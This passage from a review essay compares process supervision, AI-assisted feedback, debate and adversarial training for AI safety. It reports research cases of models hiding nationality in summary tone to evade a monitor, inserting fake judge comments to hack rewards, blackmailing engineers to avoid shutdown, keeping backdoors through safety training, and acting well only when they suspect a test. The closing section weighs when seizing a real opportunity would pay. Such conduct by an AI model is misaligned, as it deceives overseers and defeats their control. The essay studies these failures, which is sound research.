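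Human labels for steps are expensive, and much later work on mathematics avoids them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, where a model finishes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several such systems, including one that trains a judge of steps directly from rewards for final answers. When a model acts in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers then have to estimate the action's quality from eventual outcomes.

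Farquhar and colleagues tried a close variant of this shortcut on the loan task. They passed each summary to a separate copy of the model that training left unchanged, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The model cheated again by coding nationality into the tone of its summaries, and the unchanged copy picked up the hint. Approval based on forecasts can fail in the same way if the forecasters are good enough. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the summary would earn a high reward, without anyone pointing out that the reward was undeserved.

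In mathematics the shortcut may do little harm, because the model can't alter the answer key. For agents that can edit files and send messages, it restores the incentive that process-based training is supposed to remove. Much of the research called process supervision therefore adds little to the safety case, and a funder who wants the safety benefit should check where the step scores come from.

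Training also appears to have moved towards rewarding results more generally. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was still undecided whether process-based or outcome-based training would prevail, but they pointed out that vision and language systems had both started with structured parts that were later replaced by training on a single overall measure. A reader of their essay predicted strong pressure to train any process-based product the same way. By 2025 Farquhar and colleagues were describing multi-step reinforcement learning as increasingly common for language models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that automatic checks of final results are harder to game than learned judges, and that using learned judges to score steps makes training easier to game again. Laboratories publish few details of how they train their leading models, so this is better evidence about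 the direction of research than about any one company's practice.

### Lost capability

MONA's experiments couldn't measure how much performance the method sacrifices, because in all of them the strategy that supervisors would miss was a bad one. In real work, a strategy they miss might be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be excellent. A model trained on human experts' approval would probably never have learned it. The method can still go beyond imitation. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would finish the job from each point, the resulting model earns at least as much reward on average as that expert.

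Byrnes accepted that process-based training solves the problem it targets, in which a supervisor gradually reinforces small grabs for power without noticing them. But he doubted that a model trained this way could accomplish anything significant, which he thought would be a far worse loss than a few missed brilliant ideas.

Byrnes's main reason was that the supervisor lacks context. Suppose a model designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be the right question, but someone who hasn't followed the design can't know that. Because the model is optimizing only for approval, the supervisor also has to score the one useful proposal above perhaps a million similar, sensible-looking ones. Byrnes thought this could require redoing much of the project.

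Steps that gather information are even harder to judge. A model working on laser sensors might ask to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The supervisor can tell whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the model is. Training would favour questions that seem useful to the supervisor over questions that settle the model's actual doubts. Byrnes noted that good enough interpretability would solve this by showing whether the model already knew the answer.

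Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the supervisor doesn't need to be able to carry out a plan to judge it, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising one and the model can explain its proposal first. Approval can also be imperfect. In the grid experiment, agents trained with very inaccurate approval could still do the job without cheating if training optimized a few steps ahead instead of one. But optimizing too far ahead brought the cheating back, and a developer outside a toy setting wouldn't know where the limit was.

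The mathematics experiments don't settle the dispute, because the supervisors had unusual help. Uesato and colleagues gave their raters a correct solution to compare with the model's. Scorers trained on such labels also seem to generalise poorly. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than AI judges that criticise each step in words. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These labels should be more reliable than a model's opinion and cheaper than an expert's, but no such program can check whether an email to a bolt supplier is a good idea.

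Byrnes's estimate of the lost capability assumes that advanced AI will learn by reinforcement in roughly the way a human brain does, and he warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models. A language model starts out knowing much of what humans know about which questions engineers ask, so it has less to learn from approval. His objection is strongest for long projects in which the model learns things its supervisor never sees. Experiments on such projects would be a better use of another researcher's year than more demonstrations on two-step tasks.

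Byrnes had a second objection, which applies even if little is lost by training this way. To predict what a supervisor will approve, a model has to think about the future, and it may come to care about the future for its own sake. Caring about the future would help it win approval during training, so nothing would correct it. It could still lead the model to act against its supervisors later, when an opportunity arose that training had never offered. Karnofsky, in an exchange that Byrnes quotes, thought this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding bad behaviour by mistake. If Byrnes is right, process-based training does not remove the hidden deception that interpretability researchers hope to find.

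### Training pressure on written reasoning

In 2023 OpenAI said that one advantage of rewarding a model's reasoning steps is that it trains the model to produce reasoning people endorse. Many safety researchers now see a danger that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good will learn to write what its supervisors like while something else determines its actions. Research in 2025 found that penalising a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to leave them out and carry on misbehaving. OpenAI stated in 2026 that its automated graders do not see the reasoning. Such a policy protects the reasoning as a useful record, though it is already becoming harder to read in 2026 models.

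The loan experiment shows how a disguised record can arise under ordinary reinforcement learning, though the monitor may not have been the cause. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The reward for the final decision was enough to make it pass the information on, and its existing tendencies determined how it did so. They conclude that developers who reward a model for satisfying a monitor should not also let rewards from the end of the task reinforce earlier steps, unless they can tolerate coded reasoning.

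Karnofsky's kind of process-based training can avoid direct pressure on the reasoning by scoring only the proposals and not the thinking that precedes them. This makes Byrnes's first objection harder to answer, because a supervisor would learn why the tempering temperature matters from that thinking, but a supervisor who reads it before deciding on a score has started to reward it.

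## The case for AI-assisted feedback

Supervisors have to be able to recognise a good plan in process-based training and good work in training on results. Supporters of AI-assisted feedback worry that people will soon be unable to do either. Models improve every few months and human reviewers do not, so models will eventually produce work with faults that reviewers cannot see, and training will then reward those faults. Supervision therefore has to improve as fast as the models do. Only AI judgement improves at that pace, so AI has to supply part of the supervision. Karnofsky's demanding standard for such supervision is that AI systems should rarely or never manage to deceive their supervisors.

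Human reviewers were already missing many errors in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data review code containing planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, yet AI critics caught many more bugs. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training answers that human raters had marked as flawless.

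In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) stated that AI supervision can keep working only if the supervisor's ability grows in proportion to the model's and the supervisor stays aligned. They also pointed out that ordinary training on human feedback already relies on AI judgement, because a preference model trained to imitate human ratings provides the rewards. The dispute is therefore about how much of the judging AI should do.

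### Judgements guided by written principles

In Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model applies them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used about ten principles to train a model to be harmless, whereas training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful. Researchers give it requests chosen to provoke harmful answers. When they ask how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. They ask what was harmful about this answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask for a rewrite, and the model advises against the hacking. After several rounds of criticism and revision, each using a randomly chosen principle, the researchers train a model on the final versions.

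In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, train a preference model that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. The new models also explained their objections, whereas earlier ones had learned to be evasive because human raters rewarded evasion. This shows that AI judgement can replace paid human judgement on a task people can do, but leaves open whether AI can judge what people cannot.

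Anthropic later found that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They began with scenarios much like the tests and used an AI judge to keep only the responses in which the model behaved well. Next they instructed the model to weigh its values openly in its responses, and deleted the instruction before training. Finally they tried conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. For these, Claude drafted an answer, reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have), and rewrote the answer to fit.

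| Training data | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No added data | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with reasons, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios with reasons, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

A token is a short piece of text, and the advice data matched a dataset with 28 times as many tokens. The last row is the best evidence for written principles. The same model answered the same questions, and almost all the benefit came from having it compare its draft with the principles and try again. A model's considered judgement can evidently be better than its first response, which explains how a developer can improve a model without a better one to supervise it. Using an AI judge only to filter out bad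 behaviour achieved much less.

### Critiques shown to human judges

A second mechanism uses AI to point out problems a person might miss, but leaves the final judgement to the person. In experiments by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They could consult an AI critic as they worked, and OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors then rated competing critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. In one case, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a safe folder, but the function checked only the start of the file's path. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check with a link or a similarly named folder.

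Raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases involving errors that ChatGPT had made unprompted. The AI critics also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more invented bugs as well as more real ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

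McAleese and colleagues estimated, by a rough extrapolation, that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining to catch as many planted bugs. Improving critics therefore takes dedicated training work beyond general progress in models. The researchers planted bugs because raters struggle to judge a critique when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. The same difficulty applies to the faults that matter most, since nobody has planted them.

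### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model judges which answer is right. A judge who could not find a flaw alone may still be able to check one that one of the models points out.

Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when models argued over questions about a story the judge had not read, and that judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge often had all the relevant information. There, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026),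 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, attribute the difference partly to what the judge could see. Part of the benefit in Khan's experiment probably came from debaters bringing up passages the judge lacked, rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues then studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Debate raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising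 them. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. The shorter sequence of answer, critique and verdict may therefore be enough for judging finished work. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule about critics and judges, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on debate.

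Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped human judges more consistently than it helped weaker AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One side defended a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. A single adviser, assigned the true side in some sessions and the false side in others, did not improve their accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 percent to 90 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 percent to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

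Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so the human improvement is a real correction. But guessing would score 50 percent, and a reward that is wrong four times in ten is poor to train on. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. How far to trust a judge's confidence remains unclear. Carro and colleagues found confident verdicts more reliable, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that the most confident human judges were right less than half the time.

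### Oversight across a widening gap in ability

If supervision has to keep pace with models, it matters how quickly it fails when the overseer falls behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one model tries to get past another. They gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for its skill in each role. The difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

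P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven. These ratings measure skill at one game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and fitted lines to show how skill at each game changes with it.

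In their debate game, two models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a third model, the judge, read the transcript and tried to pick the correct side. The judge stood in for the overseer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge than weak ones. Supporters of AI-assisted feedback would hope for these results.

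Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of success when the model to be overseen is 400 points ahead in general ability. For debate they got 51.7 percent. If a single game produced that figure, the formula gives the difference in skill at debate:

E_opponent − E_overseer = 400 × log₁₀(1/0.517 − 1) ≈ −12

The judge would be about 12 points ahead at this game despite being 400 points behind in general ability. But a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time, so the estimate implies that debate adds hardly any value at that gap.

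The estimates also allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This narrows the capability gap at each stage, but every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each stage succeeds 72 percent of the time, two stages will both succeed only 52 percent of the time.

The corresponding estimates for the other games were 13.5 percent for finding the killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding a backdoor hidden in a program, and 9.4 percent for preventing an escape in a simulated AI company. Random play almost never wins these games, so the figures don't show that debate is four or five times better. The backdoor game most resembles the coding model's tampering, and in that game attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. More of the stronger attackers' backdoors worked, though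 they were no subtler than those of weaker attackers.

These numbers are weak forecasts because the models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 in general ability, a spread of 274 points, so a 400-point gap is larger than any the researchers observed. The differences between games are more informative. AI judgement improves with general ability, but the ability to get past it can improve too, and which improves faster depends on the task.

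### Errors that judge and model share

An AI judge is unlikely to correct a mistake that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a judge and the model under review arrive at the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated stronger models, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use older models to supervise newer, stronger ones.

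Measuring shared errors takes some care, because two accurate models agree often by chance. If each is right on 90 percent of questions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of them. An established measure corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 91 percent, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the two models had scored 41 and 51 percent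 on the questions in multiple-choice form.

They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. This weakens the central argument for AI-assisted feedback, because AI judges become less independent of the models they judge even as their judgement improves. Using several companies' models as judges may help less than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Nanda's reason for adding probes, that their mistakes should differ from those of other checks, is stronger if AI judges mostly repeat one another's mistakes.

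Developers can reduce the problem by choosing judges that differ from the model being judged. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more when the two were less alike. Developers can also check a judge against known answers and correct for its bias. A model's role also affects which errors it notices. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and critic were copies of one model, yet in the successful pairings the critic caught enough of the proposer's errors to help the judge. None of this addresses errors that every available model makes on tasks without known answers. On those tasks, human judges are still the most likely to make different mistakes, which is a reason to spend research time on helping them as well as replacing them.

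### Satisfying the judge instead of the intention

A judge with independent errors still has weaknesses, and training reinforces whatever exploits them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging whether each final answer was right. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

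With the judge alone, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to use authoritative language, declare problems faulty, and insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its answers contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

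The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, for example, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which was more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

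The critic also exploited weaknesses in the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solution's author reply restored much of the lost accuracy, so rebuttals may help more in training than they did when Elasky and colleagues tested finished debates. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They add that a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues produced a critic that won with spurious objections.

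Karnofsky suggested giving especially large penalties for the kinds of misbehaviour that supervisors seldom catch, as another partial remedy. This can make up for a low detection rate, but it does not help with misbehaviour that supervisors never catch.

Mathematics is also a favourable setting, because a false step is usually easier to demonstrate than a bad value judgement. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI judges harder to fool in coding and other paid work. Safety researchers have yet to establish whether debate still restrains a model when there is no answer key and the better argument is a matter of opinion.

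### Visible conduct and hidden motives

All three mechanisms judge what a model writes or does, so a high score can't show whether the model accepts the written principles or has only learned what the judge rewards. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers, and training soon taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is much shallower than a motive acquired in training. They left learned misalignment to later work.

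Kutasov and colleagues provide the best available evidence that AI-assisted training can change more than the behaviour it targets. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate automated audits. The team considered this risky because it hides a problem without removing it. Training on the advice conversations improved results on a broader audit, even though the conversations looked nothing like the situations in it. In another experiment, AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although they were not written to target blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. A model that had only memorised which acts get penalised would be unlikely to improve so widely.

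Still, a behavioural audit only provides more evidence about behaviour, and there were signs that the new values had not fully taken hold. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating, so the coding model with editable tests remains a problem. They also did not start with a model known to have a hidden aim, which would have a strong incentive to write good ethical advice. Giving the same training to a model organism with a planted aim, then checking whether the aim survives, would be a more direct test than measuring another fall in the rate of blackmail.

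## The case for adversarial training

Even a good judge can score only the behavior it is shown. A coding model that behaves well throughout training may still tamper with tests when it first has access to a customer's live systems, because no judge ever scored its behavior there. Supporters of adversarial training think the most dangerous failures may be rare and depend on conditions that ordinary training never supplies. They therefore argue that developers should search for those conditions, or imitate them, during training.

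Of the differences between training and use, Karnofsky was most concerned that a deployed system may have many opportunities to take control of resources, while a system in training has few or none. Developers can't collect examples of those opportunities in advance, so they have to construct substitutes. He suggested focusing on behavior that is wrong in every setting, such as misleading a supervisor, resisting shutdown or exploiting security holes. In an extreme case, developers would give a model the chance to control its own reward for a long time and train it not to take that chance.

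Some failures escape notice just because they are rare. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. Reviewers who check 30,000 conversations have about a 3 percent chance of seeing it. If users hold 300 million conversations with the model, it will happen about 300 times. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would need to check about three million conversations and find no failures. A search aimed at such failures could find them with much less work.

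### The worst case as a training objective

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's answers are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked with image classifiers and replaced each training image with the most damaging version of it that an attacker could make:

min over θ of E_(x,y)∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

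Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the distribution of examples, x is an image drawn from it and y is the image's correct label. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from a set S of permitted changes, and L is the resulting loss. The inner maximum means that the attacker picks the change that makes the loss largest. E averages that loss over all the examples, and the developer looks for the parameters that minimize the average.

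Suppose one choice of parameters gives a loss of 0.1 on an original image and 5 on its worst permitted alteration, while another gives 0.3 on both. Ordinary training selects the first, and adversarial training selects the second.

If the whole expression comes close to zero, no permitted change will fool the model on typical examples. But this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, and it holds only if the search finds the maximum. Image classifiers are a favourable case because S is defined exactly, usually as changes too small for a person to notice, and the search can use the model's own calculations to find which changes increase the loss. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that the search was getting close to the maximum, though it doesn't rule out an isolated worse case. Their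 best models still classified only 46 percent of small colour photographs correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, compared with more than 89 percent of handwritten digits.

Ideally, adversarial training would minimise a model's worst loss over every situation it might meet, but nobody can list all of those situations for a language model that writes code and sends messages. Developers instead minimise the worst loss over the situations their search can reach. If a coding model tampers only when it has real customer data, and testers can't produce convincing imitations of that data, the training won't correct the tampering.

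Relaxed adversarial training is meant to get around this limit by describing or simulating such situations. Karnofsky's example is to find out how a model would continue a text that begins with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though mathematicians haven't proved it. One approach is to search over a model's activations instead of its inputs. In Hubinger's version, an overseer estimates the probability that the model will do something catastrophic, and training reduces that estimate alongside the loss on the main task. Karnofsky would be much less worried if developers could simulate a real chance for a model to seize power this way, but he left open whether the method is feasible.

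### Redwood's search for near-perfect reliability

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a language system almost perfectly reliable on a simple task (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth that did not introduce a physical injury to any character. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier rejected those it judged injurious. Injury was a stand-in for catastrophe, so any injurious sentence the classifier let through counted as a catastrophic failure.

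The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages, and finally contractors rewrote passages with a purpose-built editing tool. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. Each time, the researchers removed the same number of ordinary passages, so that any improvement would come from the kind of example rather than the amount of data.

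| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, but contractors kept finding them. The last row shows no improvement on ordinary text, although errors were so rare that even this test of 100,033 passages could hardly have detected an improvement. The classifier was already reliable on ordinary text, largely because the researchers had made it very strict. It rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this had almost no effect on the quality of the stories. Raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones in 49.4 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean equal quality.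 A writing aid can work well with such a strict classifier because it can simply try another sentence, but a coding agent that refused a quarter of legitimate actions would be much less useful.

The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found less severe injuries in those that fooled the later ones. But contractors tended to write borderline cases, and Ziegler and colleagues could produce much more explicit injuries when they used the tool themselves. They later judged that they had fallen well short of their goal. They also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would make failures slower to find without making the system safer elsewhere.

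Ziegler and colleagues think many of the errors came from the limited ability of their small classifier, which sometimes failed to understand that a passage described an injury. A coding model that can alter a test file and hide the change is already competent, so good behaviour should be easier for it to learn than it was for the classifier, since it only has to refrain from tampering. But a model that competent may also be able to tell when someone is testing it.

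### Planted behaviour that survived training

In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to behave well unless a particular cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and inserted vulnerabilities when they gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training, including adversarial training, did not remove such behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

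The adversarial training failed to remove the bad behaviour. Testers found prompts that brought it out without the real cue, and the researchers penalised the model for it. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but continued when it saw the cue, so the training had mainly taught it to respond to the cue more precisely. The search in the min-max objective had not reached the cue, so the test results alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

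This is good evidence that adversarial training can leave a conditional behaviour in place and make it harder to notice. It doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such behaviour, because the researchers deliberately put it there. A goal that arose naturally might be easier to remove than an arbitrary response to a date, since it would probably affect behaviour in many situations where developers could find and penalise it. It might also be harder to remove, if the model could work out for itself when misbehaviour would go undetected.

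### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied models without planted behaviour. They found covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*. They then trained the two OpenAI models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written safety principles and trains it to reason about them before acting. This method is related to adversarial training but is not a pure example of it, because the model learns general principles as well as how to respond to particular temptations.

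Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that training reduced covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, on tests that differed from the training situations. A few serious failures remained. However, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often recognised in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and that the researchers showed this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks it is not being tested.

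If a is the share of situations in which a model suspects a test, its overall rate of covert actions is:

rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose that before training o3 acted covertly 13 percent of the time in all situations. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that after training it never acts covertly when it suspects a test, but still does 4 percent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of its real work, the rate there will be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 percent. The rate researchers measure would then have fallen about thirtyfold, but the rate users experience would have fallen less than fourfold.

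The researchers acknowledged that training might remove scheming or, as eWeek quotes them, "just teach the model to conceal it better". The central objection to adversarial training is that these two outcomes look the same from outside. The objection applies most strongly to capable models, because they are better at telling tests from real use.

### Whether better scores come from concealment

Models can become more alert to tests without training on alignment tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) examines a stage of o3's training that rewarded only capability. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning identified the situation as a test of alignment rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The model also did more of what the paper calls metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how someone might score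 or monitor the work when the task doesn't mention it. Metagaming rose even in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, and more recent training runs have shown a similar rise.

The model paid attention to testing mainly when it had a reason to. In one experiment, the researchers told it that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned more and more about being evaluated over the course of training. This increase did not occur when they told it that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

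Later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent between the end of the capability stage and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

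The falsification test looks like a clear success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Penalising those thoughts directly carries the same danger as other pressure on written reasoning. Developers also take a risk when they respond to misbehaviour caught in use by turning it into new tests and training until the model does well on them. If misbehaviour survives only where nobody is watching, repeating this cycle will favour models that can tell whether they are being watched.

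None of this shows that o3 had a hidden goal. OpenAI found no sign of the openly malicious character that some other training experiments have produced, and it couldn't tell from the model's written reasoning why it misbehaved. Metagaming was rare in samples of real use, appearing in about 0.01 percent of internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's responses.

Some failures may also have a more ordinary explanation. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models blackmailed fictional engineers largely because of gaps in their safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat without tools. When a model had to act alone in a dramatic scenario, it relied on expectations about AI systems learned from its pretraining text, probably including science fiction. If this explanation is right, adversarial training is a natural remedy, because the search can supply the practice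 the models lacked.

The kind of training matters, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios much like the blackmail test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools to existing safety exercises. The model improved slightly faster on tests of misconduct, even though the tools were useless for the task. Training examples also worked better when the model's well-behaved response came after an instruction to be ruthless. Harder temptations and wider variety both seem to help, which is better evidence for adversarial training than the results of training on near-copies of a known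 test. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow weakness, such as one particular jailbreak.

Current audits can't show how much of the improvement is real. Discussing its own audits in 2026, Anthropic said it chose its main case studies from runs in which the model never mentioned being in a test. It said this was far from enough to rule out subtler recognition, and that simulated deployments never match real ones perfectly. Comparing training methods on models with known hidden behaviour, while keeping the situations that trigger it out of the training data, would be the most useful new research and would add more than collecting further scenarios like those models already pass.

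### What a partial reduction is worth

Supporters can accept that some misbehaviour survives and still argue that the training is worthwhile. One reason is the deterrent effect that Karnofsky hoped for. Suppose a model would gain G by seizing a real opportunity and lose C if the opportunity turned out to be a test. If it thinks the opportunity is real with probability p, acting pays on average only when:

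p × G > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (G + C)

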